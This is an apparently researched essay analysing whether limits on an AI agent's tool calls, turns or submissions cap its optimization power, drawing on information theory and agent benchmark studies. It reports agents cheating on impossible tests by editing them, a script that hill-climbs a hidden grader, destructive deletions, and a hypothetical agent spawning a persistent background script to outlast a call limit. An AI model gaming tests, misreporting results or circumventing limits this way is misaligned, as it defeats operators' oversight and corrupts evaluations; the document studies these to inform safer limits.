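An optimization score in bits depends on the goal it is measured against. If thirty coin flips produce some random-looking sequence, the result scores 30 bits for someone who wanted exactly that sequence and almost zero for someone who wanted at least one head. Yudkowsky would infer a mind that wanted the sequence only if assuming a mind with a goal made future events shorter to describe. A goal invented afterwards to fit the flips takes as long to describe as the flips do, so it fails this test. The operator of a software agent can usually measure against the goal in the prompt. But the safety worry is that the agent might pursue some other goal, and the operator can't calculate the bits toward a goal that nobody has identified.

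The choice of reference matters just as much. Suppose that one in 2²⁰ (about a million) possible edits to a program fixes a bug. Finding such an edit counts as 20 bits of optimization when compared with random edits, but 1 bit when compared with a competent programmer who would succeed half the time. Yudkowsky notes that people often make the second kind of comparison without realizing it, because a solution they can easily see doesn't seem improbable to them.

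A third reference is the world without the agent. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* uses this reference, describing the measure as how improbable it is that the goal would be fulfilled if the process were not present. This gives odd results for software agents. If nobody runs the agent, the file almost certainly stays as it is, so even a trivial correction has a probability near zero and gets a very high score. An agent that takes the same number of actions at random is a better comparison for finding out what a limit on actions restricts.

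Yudkowsky's formula also ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of rival measures, describes an alternative from the researcher John Wentworth. He converts any scale of preferences into a probability distribution that gives preferred outcomes higher probability, so doing better on the goal means reaching states that take fewer bits to describe under that distribution. His measure does not include the number of actions either.

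### Optimization as recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* offers a rival view. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program may take longer, but it still reaches the same answer. Similarly, a team of builders will rebuild a wall that someone takes down overnight. Colliding billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball a few inches changes where they all come to rest.

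Yudkowsky judges optimization by how improbable the outcome was, and Flint by what the process can recover from. On Flint's view, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system because a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system a stronger optimizer, because it can then withstand more kinds of disturbance.

On Flint's view, a limit on actions seems to restrict optimization directly, because an agent needs actions to notice a disturbance and repair it. Suppose in the run that repaired auth.ts, a colleague undoes the agent's edit just before the tests run. With a limit of four turns, the agent has one turn left for another edit. If the colleague undoes that one too, the file stays broken, whereas an agent without a limit could keep repairing it.

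However, an agent can use a single action to set up a system that does the recovering. Flint writes that people can start such a process and then leave it to run. With one command, an agent can start a background script that checks a file every minute and restores it whenever someone has changed it. The harness counts one tool call, but the script keeps undoing changes for as long as the machine runs.

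### The most that n actions can do

A limit does put a ceiling on optimization, which can be derived exactly. Suppose an agent takes n actions and picks each one from A possibilities. Before each choice it has seen everything that has happened so far, which is the history h. It picks action a with probability π(a|h), and the environment returns the result o with probability E(o|h,a). The probability of a whole run is the product of all these terms:

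P(run) = π(a₁|h₁) · E(o₁|h₁,a₁) · … · π(aₙ|hₙ) · E(oₙ|hₙ,aₙ)

An agent that acts at random picks each action with probability 1/A, so the probability of the same run is

Q(run) = (1/A) · E(o₁|h₁,a₁) · … · (1/A) · E(oₙ|hₙ,aₙ)

The environment's terms are identical in both lines, because a file has the same contents whichever agent opens it. When one divides the first line by the second, they cancel:

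P(run) / Q(run) = Aⁿ · π(a₁|h₁) · … · π(aₙ|hₙ) ≤ Aⁿ

The inequality holds because no probability is greater than one, so no run is more than Aⁿ times as likely with the agent as with random actions. The same limit applies to any outcome, since an outcome is a set of runs that end in a certain way. In bits, the limit is n log₂ A. The relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average of log₂(P/Q) over the agent's own runs, so it can't exceed n log₂ A either.

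An agent with ten yes-or-no choices can therefore apply at most 10 bits of optimization. If random choices would hit some target once in 2²⁰ tries, the agent's chance of hitting it is at most 2¹⁰ times as high, or about one in a thousand. This limit holds however capable the model is and however long it thinks. It also holds for agents that gather information before they act, because reading a file is one of the n actions and the file's contents are part of the environment's terms.

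But tool calls are rarely yes-or-no choices. An agent writes each call as text, and a 200-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 100,000²⁰⁰ possibilities, which is 200 × 16.6, or about 3,300 bits. Hitting a target as small as one in a trillion takes only 40 bits. Lowering the limit from fifty such commands to five reduces the maximum from 166,000 bits to 16,600, which is still about 400 times what that target requires.

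The ceiling is this high partly because random tokens almost always produce gibberish, so any working command would be very unlikely to appear by chance. A stricter reference might choose at random between two sensible continuations at every token. The ceiling for the command would then be 200 bits, still five times what a one-in-a-trillion target requires.

If an agent starts a subagent with a 30-token instruction, the calculation treats everything the subagent does as part of the environment, whose terms cancel. The first agent's share is therefore at most 30 × 16.6, or about 500 bits, even if the subagent works for hours. The subagent's own steering counts only if one treats the two as a single agent and includes the subagent's choices in n.

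### Three agents with ten calls each

The ceiling is the most optimization possible, and an agent may achieve less in practice. For example, three agents might each have a limit of ten tool calls and use all of them. The first fixes a bug by reading nine files, each chosen from 1,024, and then making the one edit out of 2²⁰ that works. The second configures a program by correctly answering ten yes-or-no questions. The third makes ten random writes, each one of 2²⁰ possible edits.

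| Agent | Highest possible score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | 110 bits | 20 bits |
| Configuration agent | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Random writer | 200 bits | About 0 |

Under the formula, the repair agent can score up to 10 bits for each of its nine reads and up to 20 for its edit. The actual scores depend on how often random choices would have done as well. A random edit would have fixed the bug once in 2²⁰ tries, and random answers would have been right on all ten questions once in 1,024 tries.

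The random writer has the highest ceiling and achieves the least, whatever damage its writes may do. It can still score above zero on a goal that ranks outcomes finely, because a random outcome sometimes ranks high by luck. Under Yudkowsky's formula, this luck adds about 1.4 bits on average (1/ln 2). Scoring the plan instead of the outcome removes it. Yudkowsky describes a version of the measure that does this by comparing a plan's expected result with those of all possible plans. A policy of writing at random would score zero by that version.

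The three agents are invented, but Gao and Peng's unlimited runs also show that more actions needn't mean more optimization. The longest of those runs solved the fewest tasks.

### What looking adds

The repair agent made only one change, and its other nine calls were reads. Without the reads, it would have had to choose the edit blindly, with about one chance in a million of getting it right. To be sure of the edit, it needed 20 bits of information, or a little over two bits per read on average. A source file can easily supply that much. But if each read had returned only a pass or a fail, the nine together would have supplied at most 9 bits, leaving the agent with at best one chance in 2¹¹, or 2,048, of picking the right edit.

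The relation between looking and control has a precise form. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller that acts on a system whose state is uncertain. They measured the uncertainty by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the state down. A controller can act blindly, as a handbrake does, or it can look first and choose its action accordingly. They proved that

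reduction in entropy with looking ≤ largest reduction without looking + information gathered

so each bit of information buys at most one extra bit of reduction.

Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, the controller gains nothing, because the two states are still equally likely after a flip. If it looks first and flips only a 1, the system always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the observation supplies only 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

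The controller wouldn't need to observe the state if it had an action that set it to 0 from either position. In the same way, an agent that replaces a settings file with a clean copy doesn't need to know what was in the old one. The agent that deleted four hundred files from a desktop removed all uncertainty about the desktop without opening any of them. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy. The deletion is an example, because it left the desktop in a completely predictable state that nobody wanted.

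The proof in their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), shows why the two terms add up. Observing the system reduces uncertainty about its state by the amount of information gathered. The controller learns nothing more before it acts, so its action can remove only as much further uncertainty as a blind controller could.

The theorem covers one observation followed by one action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit. Touchette and Lloyd also give a version for longer sequences, which counts only the information each observation adds to the history of the control so far. An agent that opens an unchanged file a second time therefore uses another tool call but gains no information, unless the harness has condensed its context and lost the details. The repeated file views that Bai and colleagues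 found in expensive runs raise the action count without giving the agent much more information to act on.

### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a single observed bit could unlock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers that there is no upper limit. The proof uses a rule under which an action takes full effect only if its first bits match the bits observed.

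Suppose an agent can send a message of 1,000 bits, but the message gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden bit, and otherwise the receiver gets a blank. An agent that doesn't know the hidden bit loses half its messages, so it conveys about 500 bits per message on average. An agent that knows the hidden bit can match it every time and use the other 999 bits freely. Observing one bit therefore adds about 499 bits to what the agent can bring about.

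A password is a more extreme case. Suppose a system accepts a million-bit message from anyone who includes the right 50-bit password. An agent without the password guesses it once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so it can convey about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average, while an agent with the password can convey the full million bits in one attempt.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because of how they define the term for acting without looking. It is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, not just from the actual one. One possible starting point is a system whose password the controller already has, and from there a single blind action can set a million bits. The theorem then allows a reduction of a million bits plus the 50 bits of the password. It remains true but no longer restricts anything of interest. (The ceiling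 of n log₂ A also holds, because an action that carries a million bits of text has a correspondingly large A.)

How much an agent can do within a tool-call limit depends on which files it reads. Opening an empty file and opening a file that contains the password to a company's database each count as one call, but with the password, the agent can rewrite every record with one more command.

### How many choices it takes to recognize a goal

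The number of actions bears more directly on a related quantity, the evidence that an agent has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how well they can predict its choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal. For each level of success at the goal, they take the behavior that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They find the level whose behavior best predicts what the agent does, and measure how much better those predictions are than uniform guessing.

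In one of their examples, a block of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the correct direction an 80% chance, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

The score provably lies between zero and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. For n decisions with A options each, the upper bound is n log₂ A, the same as the ceiling on optimization. Uniform guessing is one of the candidate predictions and scores zero, so the best candidate can't score less. No prediction can give the agent's actual choice a probability above 1, and uniform guessing gives it 1/A, so each decision contributes at most log₂ A. An agent reaches the upper bound by following the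 only optimal course of action for the goal. It also reaches it by following the only worst one, because the score doesn't distinguish systematic success from systematic failure.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A larger decision problem leaves room for more evidence. A single yes-or-no choice can provide at most one bit, however determined the agent is. A tight limit may therefore make a goal-directed agent harder to recognize without making it less goal-directed. The researchers warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

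A commenter objected to Yudkowsky that if any real optimizer would have achieved 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce it only once in 1,024 tries. Using every level of success also deals with this objection. MacDermott and colleagues include weak optimizers among the candidates they compare, so they don't assume that an agent with a goal must be good at reaching it.

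The researchers tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it off course. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, agents' scores fell toward zero, although they all had the same choices available. In another test, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score fell as the goal grew, because more courses of action did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of deliberate steering. In both tests, measured goal-directedness changed while its ceiling stayed the same.

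An operator couldn't easily apply this measure to a coding agent. It requires trying other courses of action in the same environment, so a log of one finished run isn't enough. The result also depends on which variables the researchers choose. Any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produced, which is why MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model by the text it outputs.

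### Where a count does restrict an agent

The ceiling is useful when the actions are simple and few. Suppose an agent's only tool is a panel with four buttons, and that pressing them at random would cause a disaster once in a billion runs, whether a run has five presses or fifteen. By the formula above, an agent that makes n presses is at most 4ⁿ times as likely to cause the disaster as random pressing is.

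| Presses allowed | 4ⁿ | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | About one in a million |
| 10 | About a million | About one in a thousand |
| 15 | About a billion | No guarantee |

This guarantee holds even if the model is far more capable than any person and is trying to cause the disaster. But it weakens fourfold with each additional press, and it requires that random presses rarely cause a disaster. If they caused one once in a hundred runs, a limit of five presses would guarantee nothing. The guarantee also disappears if one of the buttons lets the agent type a command, because A then becomes astronomically large.

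A limit can also restrict an agent by leaving it too few chances to gather information. An agent that learns only pass or fail from each test needs at least twenty tests to single out one possibility in 2²⁰, however skilled it is, if all the possibilities are equally likely at the start. An agent working on an unfamiliar system also has to find out what is in it, which may be part of why longer tasks needed more tokens in UK AISI's data. If the most harmful projects are also long ones, a low limit offers some protection against them.

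How much protection a call limit provides depends on how much the agent can learn from each call. A pass-or-fail test result carries at most one bit, but the output of a command that prints 10,000 tokens can carry up to 166,000 bits. An agent can print every file in a folder with one call and learn more than it would from a hundred tests. A limit of ten calls keeps an agent from exploring a system only if the harness also restricts how much each call can return.

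### Thinking between actions

The ceiling depends on the actions an agent takes, not on the reasoning that leads to them. After its nine reads, the repair agent could hastily choose an edit, more or less at random, and score nothing, or it could work through what it had read, find the fault, and score 20 bits. It uses ten tool calls and ten turns in both cases.

An agent can replace some actions with reasoning when it can draw conclusions from what the model has already read or learned in training. It can't work out a random password the model has never seen, and if a file's contents could be anything, it has to open the file. But an agent that recognizes a common mistake from the wording of an error message may need one read where another needs nine, and a count of actions would show it as having done less.

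When an agent can already see everything relevant, it can do almost all of its optimizing by thinking. A chess player sees the whole board and makes one move per turn, whether they have considered one continuation or a million. Yudkowsky mentions a program that plays provably correct checkers from the starting position, and it makes one move per turn, just as a beginner does. Much of what software agents do is similar. An agent writing a persuasive email can draft a thousand versions in its reasoning and send the best one. If it judges them well, that choice alone provides about 10 bits of optimization in one tool call. A turn limit doesn't restrict this, and an agent with few turns left has a reason to think longer in each.

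A limit on output tokens does restrict thinking, but the number of tokens doesn't measure optimization well either. If the goal is a patch that passes the tests, the extra tokens that Bai and colleagues' models used on problems they couldn't solve added zero bits of optimization.

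## When do repeated attempts add optimization pressure?

The number of steps tracks optimization pressure when every step produces a complete attempt, a grader scores it, and the agent keeps the best one. Examples are a coding agent that submits one patch after another to a test suite, and an agent that trains many machine-learning models and hands in the most accurate. If such an agent is limited to fifty scored attempts, it can choose among at most fifty candidates. How much pressure that choice adds depends on whether the agent learns from one attempt to the next.

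### Keeping the best of n

If the attempts are independent, the agent starts afresh each time and all the extra pressure comes from picking the winner. To measure it, one can compare the distribution of the best of n results with the distribution of a single attempt by the same agent. The relative entropy between them, which is the average of log(P/Q), is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the units that natural logarithms give. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

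To derive this, give each result a percentile u between 0 and 1 by its rank among the agent's single attempts. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n lands below u only if all n attempts do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The relative entropy is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

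| Attempts | Nats | Bits | Chance that the next attempt beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 1 in 60,001 |

The pressure grows slowly because each new attempt has to beat all the earlier ones. Every additional bit takes about twice as many attempts, so an operator who halves a limit of 1,000 independent attempts removes only one bit. (For large n, the formula comes out about 1.4 bits below log₂ n. The figure would be exactly log₂ n if the winner always landed in the top 1/n of results, but it does so only about 63% of the time.)

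Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is an agent with two equally likely results, one better than the other. The relative entropy never exceeds one bit however many attempts the agent makes, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for a thousand attempts. The formula is close to exact only when the agent is unlikely to produce the same result twice.

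A pass-or-fail grader creates the same kind of tie. If one attempt passes with probability p, repeated attempts can add at most log₂(1/p) bits of optimization pressure. Retries add at most one bit for an agent that fixes a bug half the time, and at most about ten bits for an agent that fixes it once in a thousand tries.

### Attempts that build on the last score

An agent that uses each score to choose its next attempt can do much better than one that tries configurations at random. Suppose a program has twenty on-off settings, each of which raises or lowers the score independently of the others. The agent scores a starting configuration, then flips one setting at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score. After 21 scored attempts it has found the best of about a million configurations, which is 20 bits of optimization compared with random settings. Keeping the best of 21 random configurations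 gives about 3 bits.

This works because each comparison permanently settles one setting. If the settings interact, the agent may get stuck at a configuration that changing any single setting won't improve, even though a better one exists. Feedback also stops helping once it contains no new information, as when the coding tools with repair loops gained little after the third round.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with attempts that build on each other. It used 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. In one setup, eight parallel workers started each new attempt from earlier solutions, mostly the best ones. In another, the eight workers started every attempt from scratch, and the software kept the best result. The table gives the average percentile rank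 the agents would have reached among the human competitors.

| Setup | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers that build on earlier solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers that start from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One worker that builds on earlier solutions | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The workers that started from scratch had almost stopped improving by the end of the first day. After three days they had done about as well as one worker that used its earlier results, given the standard error of three to four points on each figure. Even the best setup had diminishing returns. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the results with a formula that depends on the logarithms of the hours and the number of workers.

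Agents can benefit from feedback without an elaborate search. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. An agent that always tried to improve its best solution nearly matched the best tree search, which can go back and explore other branches. The agents' final performance had no significant association with how much computing they used, so a cost limit would have been a poor guide to how well they optimized.

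### When the score rises but the goal does not

Optimizing harder for a score helps only as long as the score measures the real goal. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while progress toward the real goal stalls or reverses. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. (This is not the Gao who tested turn limits with Peng.) Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the real goal. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and they kept the answer that a small model scored highest.

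As n grew, the small model's score continued to rise, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The real gain fitted the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the relative entropy and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, where d is twice as large and the relative entropy four times as large. If the peak came at 10 attempts, for instance, the gain would vanish at about 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 attempts and then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher real scores.

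Measurement noise explains part of the gap. Suppose the score is the real quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real and half is luck. This noise can exaggerate progress, but it can't make the real quality fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must also have contributed.

Rare, very large scoring errors can make quality fall as attempts increase. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows mathematically that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme quality, optimizing the score harder becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose a bug gives a worthless solution a perfect score once in 500 attempts. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring solution ends up with a worthless one 2% of the time after ten independent attempts and 86% of the time after a thousand. Hambardzumyan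 and colleagues saw something like this when faulty evaluation code gave perfect scores regardless of the data and ruined the rest of the search.

The amount of information behind the score also matters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers found that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed relative entropy. Once K passes a level set by log M, more optimization adds nothing. To raise that level by a fixed amount, one has to multiply the data, not just add to it.

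These experiments concern single answers to prompts, and best-of-n sampling is a mild form of search. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model a little at each step, needed far more relative entropy than best-of-n sampling to reach the same peak and the same decline. They therefore warn against using relative entropy to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A given number of bits from best-of-n sampling cannot be used to predict how much an agent with feedback can optimize before its score becomes misleading.

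### Validation scores in machine-learning competitions

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, looked for the same gap in agents. They gave agents 24 hours on each of 22 Kaggle competitions. An agent wrote code to train a model, measured the model's accuracy on data the agent had set aside (the validation score), and used those scores to revise its solutions. The submitted model's score on a hidden test set determined whether it would have won a medal.

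For an agent that always revised its best solution, the medal rate implied by the validation scores rose throughout the day, but the rate on the hidden test leveled off and fell slightly. The researchers found that picking each agent's final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large difference when the best agents won medals in fewer than half of their attempts. Many agents had built a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one.

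However, the 9 to 13 point figure overstates the damage from over-optimization. Picking the solution with the highest test score also favors solutions that got lucky on the test, so this method would win extra medals even if the validation scores were unbiased.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later tested what caused the gap. In the earlier setup, each agent chose its own validation data and measured its own accuracy, so a solution could win by getting an easy split of the data. In the new setup, outside software scored every solution on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set determined the final choice. With self-measured scores, the agents' percentile rank was 56.8 after one day and 56.3 after three. In the new setup, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

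Picking the final solution on the data used to guide the search worked almost as well as picking it on the second hidden set. If the agents had been fitting their solutions to quirks of the search data, picking on the second set should have worked clearly better. The researchers conclude that noisy measurement caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect real overfitting could still appear with more computing power. The new rules changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the gain from fixing the data from the gain from taking the scoring away from the agents.

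Repeated search can thus be harmless if its score is consistent and out of the agent's reach. Three days of attempts under the new rules still improved the real result, whereas under the old rules the gains ran out within one day.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

If an agent can pass only by cheating, extra attempts can only make things worse. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the agent has to count certain numbers in a range, and an altered test expects three where the correct answer is two. The prompt tells agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes has cheated. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected value. A few created objects that compare as equal to anything.

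In the main experiments, eight models could submit up to ten times and learned after each failure which tests had failed. On average, allowing multiple submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The cheating rate rose somewhat more than the pass rate, although the two rates come from different tasks.

The effect is small compared with what ten independent chances would produce. If each submission had a separate 33% chance of cheating, 98% of runs would cheat within ten submissions. Instead, most runs that didn't cheat with a single submission didn't cheat with ten either. One reason may be that agents could make many attempts before a single submission. They had a shell and full access to the test files, so they could presumably run the tests many times before submitting.

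Letting agents report a faulty task and stop had a larger effect. When Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a special phrase, which ended the run, if they found a fault in the task, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. An operator worried about an agent cheating on tests may therefore gain more from offering this option than from lowering the limit on submissions.

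### How many attempts research agents make

Automated research loops are the clearest current example of repeated scored attempts. In a common version, which several research groups took from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change only if the score improves. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people who scaled up this loop saw Goodhart's law as its central weakness. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), such loops are known to raise their scores by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data, without real improvement.

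In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 main trials and 600 control trials, all scored by a program that they couldn't edit. The agents worked on several problems, shared their results and built on them, so the formula for independent attempts at one problem can't be used to calculate how much pressure the loop applied. For comparison, keeping the best of 1,197 independent attempts at one problem would supply about 8.8 bits.

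Some harnesses encourage more attempts instead of limiting them. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the software replies "Continue." whenever the agent stops, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. The instructions in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tell the agent to submit to the official grader after every meaningful change and to keep going until time runs out. The grader's score covers hidden datasets, so each submission gives the agent information about data it can't see.

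Most agents with free access to a grader don't seem to exploit it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a tool that scored their answers against the real test labels, and the paper mentions no tight cap on its use. The researchers flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls followed file edits with no code run in between. They flagged 210 of 4,800 runs (4.4%), and excluding these barely changed the overall results.

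The few exceptions made up to 111 calls in one run and were mostly on one task, estimating the distance of galaxies from their light. On multiple-choice astronomy questions, where an agent could change one answer at a time and watch the score, at most 1.5% of runs showed the pattern. So the opportunity to raise a score this way doesn't reliably predict that an agent will do it, at least for the models in this study.

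### Limits on submissions

A limit on tool calls can leave this kind of pressure unrestricted, because an agent can start a script with one call, however many attempts the script makes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model GLM-5.2 built classifiers for three datasets. It wrote a script that sent one candidate threshold after another to the grader, read back the accuracy on the hidden test, and kept the threshold that scored best. The grader logged 128 calls. The researchers judged that the reported lead over earlier methods was largely an artifact of this loop.

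A limit in the grader would count each of those submissions. It would not penalize an agent that reads two hundred files and submits once, because reading files does not let the agent fit its answer to the hidden test.

How much the grader reveals per submission matters as well. An agent's final answer can depend on the hidden test only through the grader's replies. If the grader answers yes or no to each of k submissions, there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of replies and so at most 2ᵏ possible final answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far luck can inflate the score of whichever answer the agent picks. On a test of m random examples, with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by at most

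√((ln N + ln 20) / 2m)

where N is the number of possible final answers. For n independent attempts, N is simply n. If the grader returns the exact score on 10,000 examples, each reply can take 10,001 values and N is 10,001ᵏ. The table gives the largest possible inflation on a test of that size, in percentage points.

| Submissions | Independent attempts | Replies of "improved" or "not improved" | Exact scores |
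|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 18.7 | 67.9 |

These are worst cases, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents fell far short of them. But the worst cases show why an operator can allow far more submissions when the attempts don't use feedback, and why a grader that returns only one bit is safer than one that returns a precise score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) used a one-bit grader, called a ladder, alongside one that returned the score. The formula doesn't include the number of turns, tokens or tool calls.

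Having few submissions can also change how agents search. In *AutoMark* (2026), agents looked for better watermarks, hidden patterns that let a detector recognize text from a language model. One GPT-6 Astra agent received 11 submissions and used 10 in about four hours on a single scheme and its variants. The eight agents that followed it had one submission left, and they built 15 new schemes and tested them locally before submitting one. In a run with Claude Opus 5, the first agent used all four of its submissions on one scheme, and later agents with a single submission each produced 12 distinct schemes.

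The researchers chose these two runs to explain their design, so they aren't a controlled comparison. They do suggest that agents with plenty of submissions use them to polish one idea. The 15 local schemes also show the weakness of limiting submissions, because the agents kept making and comparing attempts without the grader. An agent whose local test closely matches the grader can optimize as hard as before. An agent that can read the grader's tests doesn't need submissions. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped test editing, but didn't stop the subtler tricks.

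## Does the number of actions measure how much an agent changes the world?

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of how much it changes the world, because tool calls vary widely in their effects. Most change nothing, but in one 2026 case a single call deleted a company's customer database. An agent that makes half as many calls therefore doesn't necessarily change half as much.

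### How many calls change anything

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the model made 8,761 calls, about seven per run. A rule that flags every write call flagged 1,895 of them (22%), so a tool-call limit on these agents would mostly have limited reading. The total number of calls also doesn't show how many are writes. In the earlier three-agent example, the repair agent wrote in one of its ten calls and the random writer in all ten.

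Reading can have consequences too. Some of the recorded runs contained planted malicious instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular call. The rule flagged that call in 18 of them. It did not flag the call in the other 11, which depended on fetching web pages. Fetching a page can pass information to whoever runs the site.

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers many more calls and a wider range of work. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating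 independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Kind of call | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Automatic checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

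An agent that checks a system once a minute makes 1,440 calls a day at almost no risk, while an agent may need only one call to deploy a fix to a live website.

Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It also couldn't tell which actions were real. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appear to be security tests, and the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered may never have happened.

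### The chance of an irreversible action

By Claude's ratings, only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. If every call had that chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a run of n calls would contain at least one irreversible action with probability

1 − 0.992ⁿ

This comes to 7.7% for 10 calls, 55% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. If real agents behaved this way, a tool-call limit would work quite well. Lowering it from 100 to 10 would cut the chance of an irreversible action about sevenfold. (An irreversible action needn't be a harmful one, since the user may have wanted the email sent.)

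The result depends heavily on the 0.8% estimate. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate is 1.6% and the chance of at least one in 100 calls rises to 80%. If half of the calls it flagged were reversible, the chance falls to 33%.

Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, as Anthropic points out. Suppose a coding agent makes 995 calls in a run, a customer service agent makes five, and each run includes one irreversible action. Irreversible actions then make up 0.2% of the 1,000 calls. At that rate, the formula gives the customer service agent a 1% chance of doing something irreversible in its five calls, although it does so in every run. Software engineering, where agents often make long series of calls, accounts for nearly half of Anthropic's sample.

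### Why real runs depart from the formula

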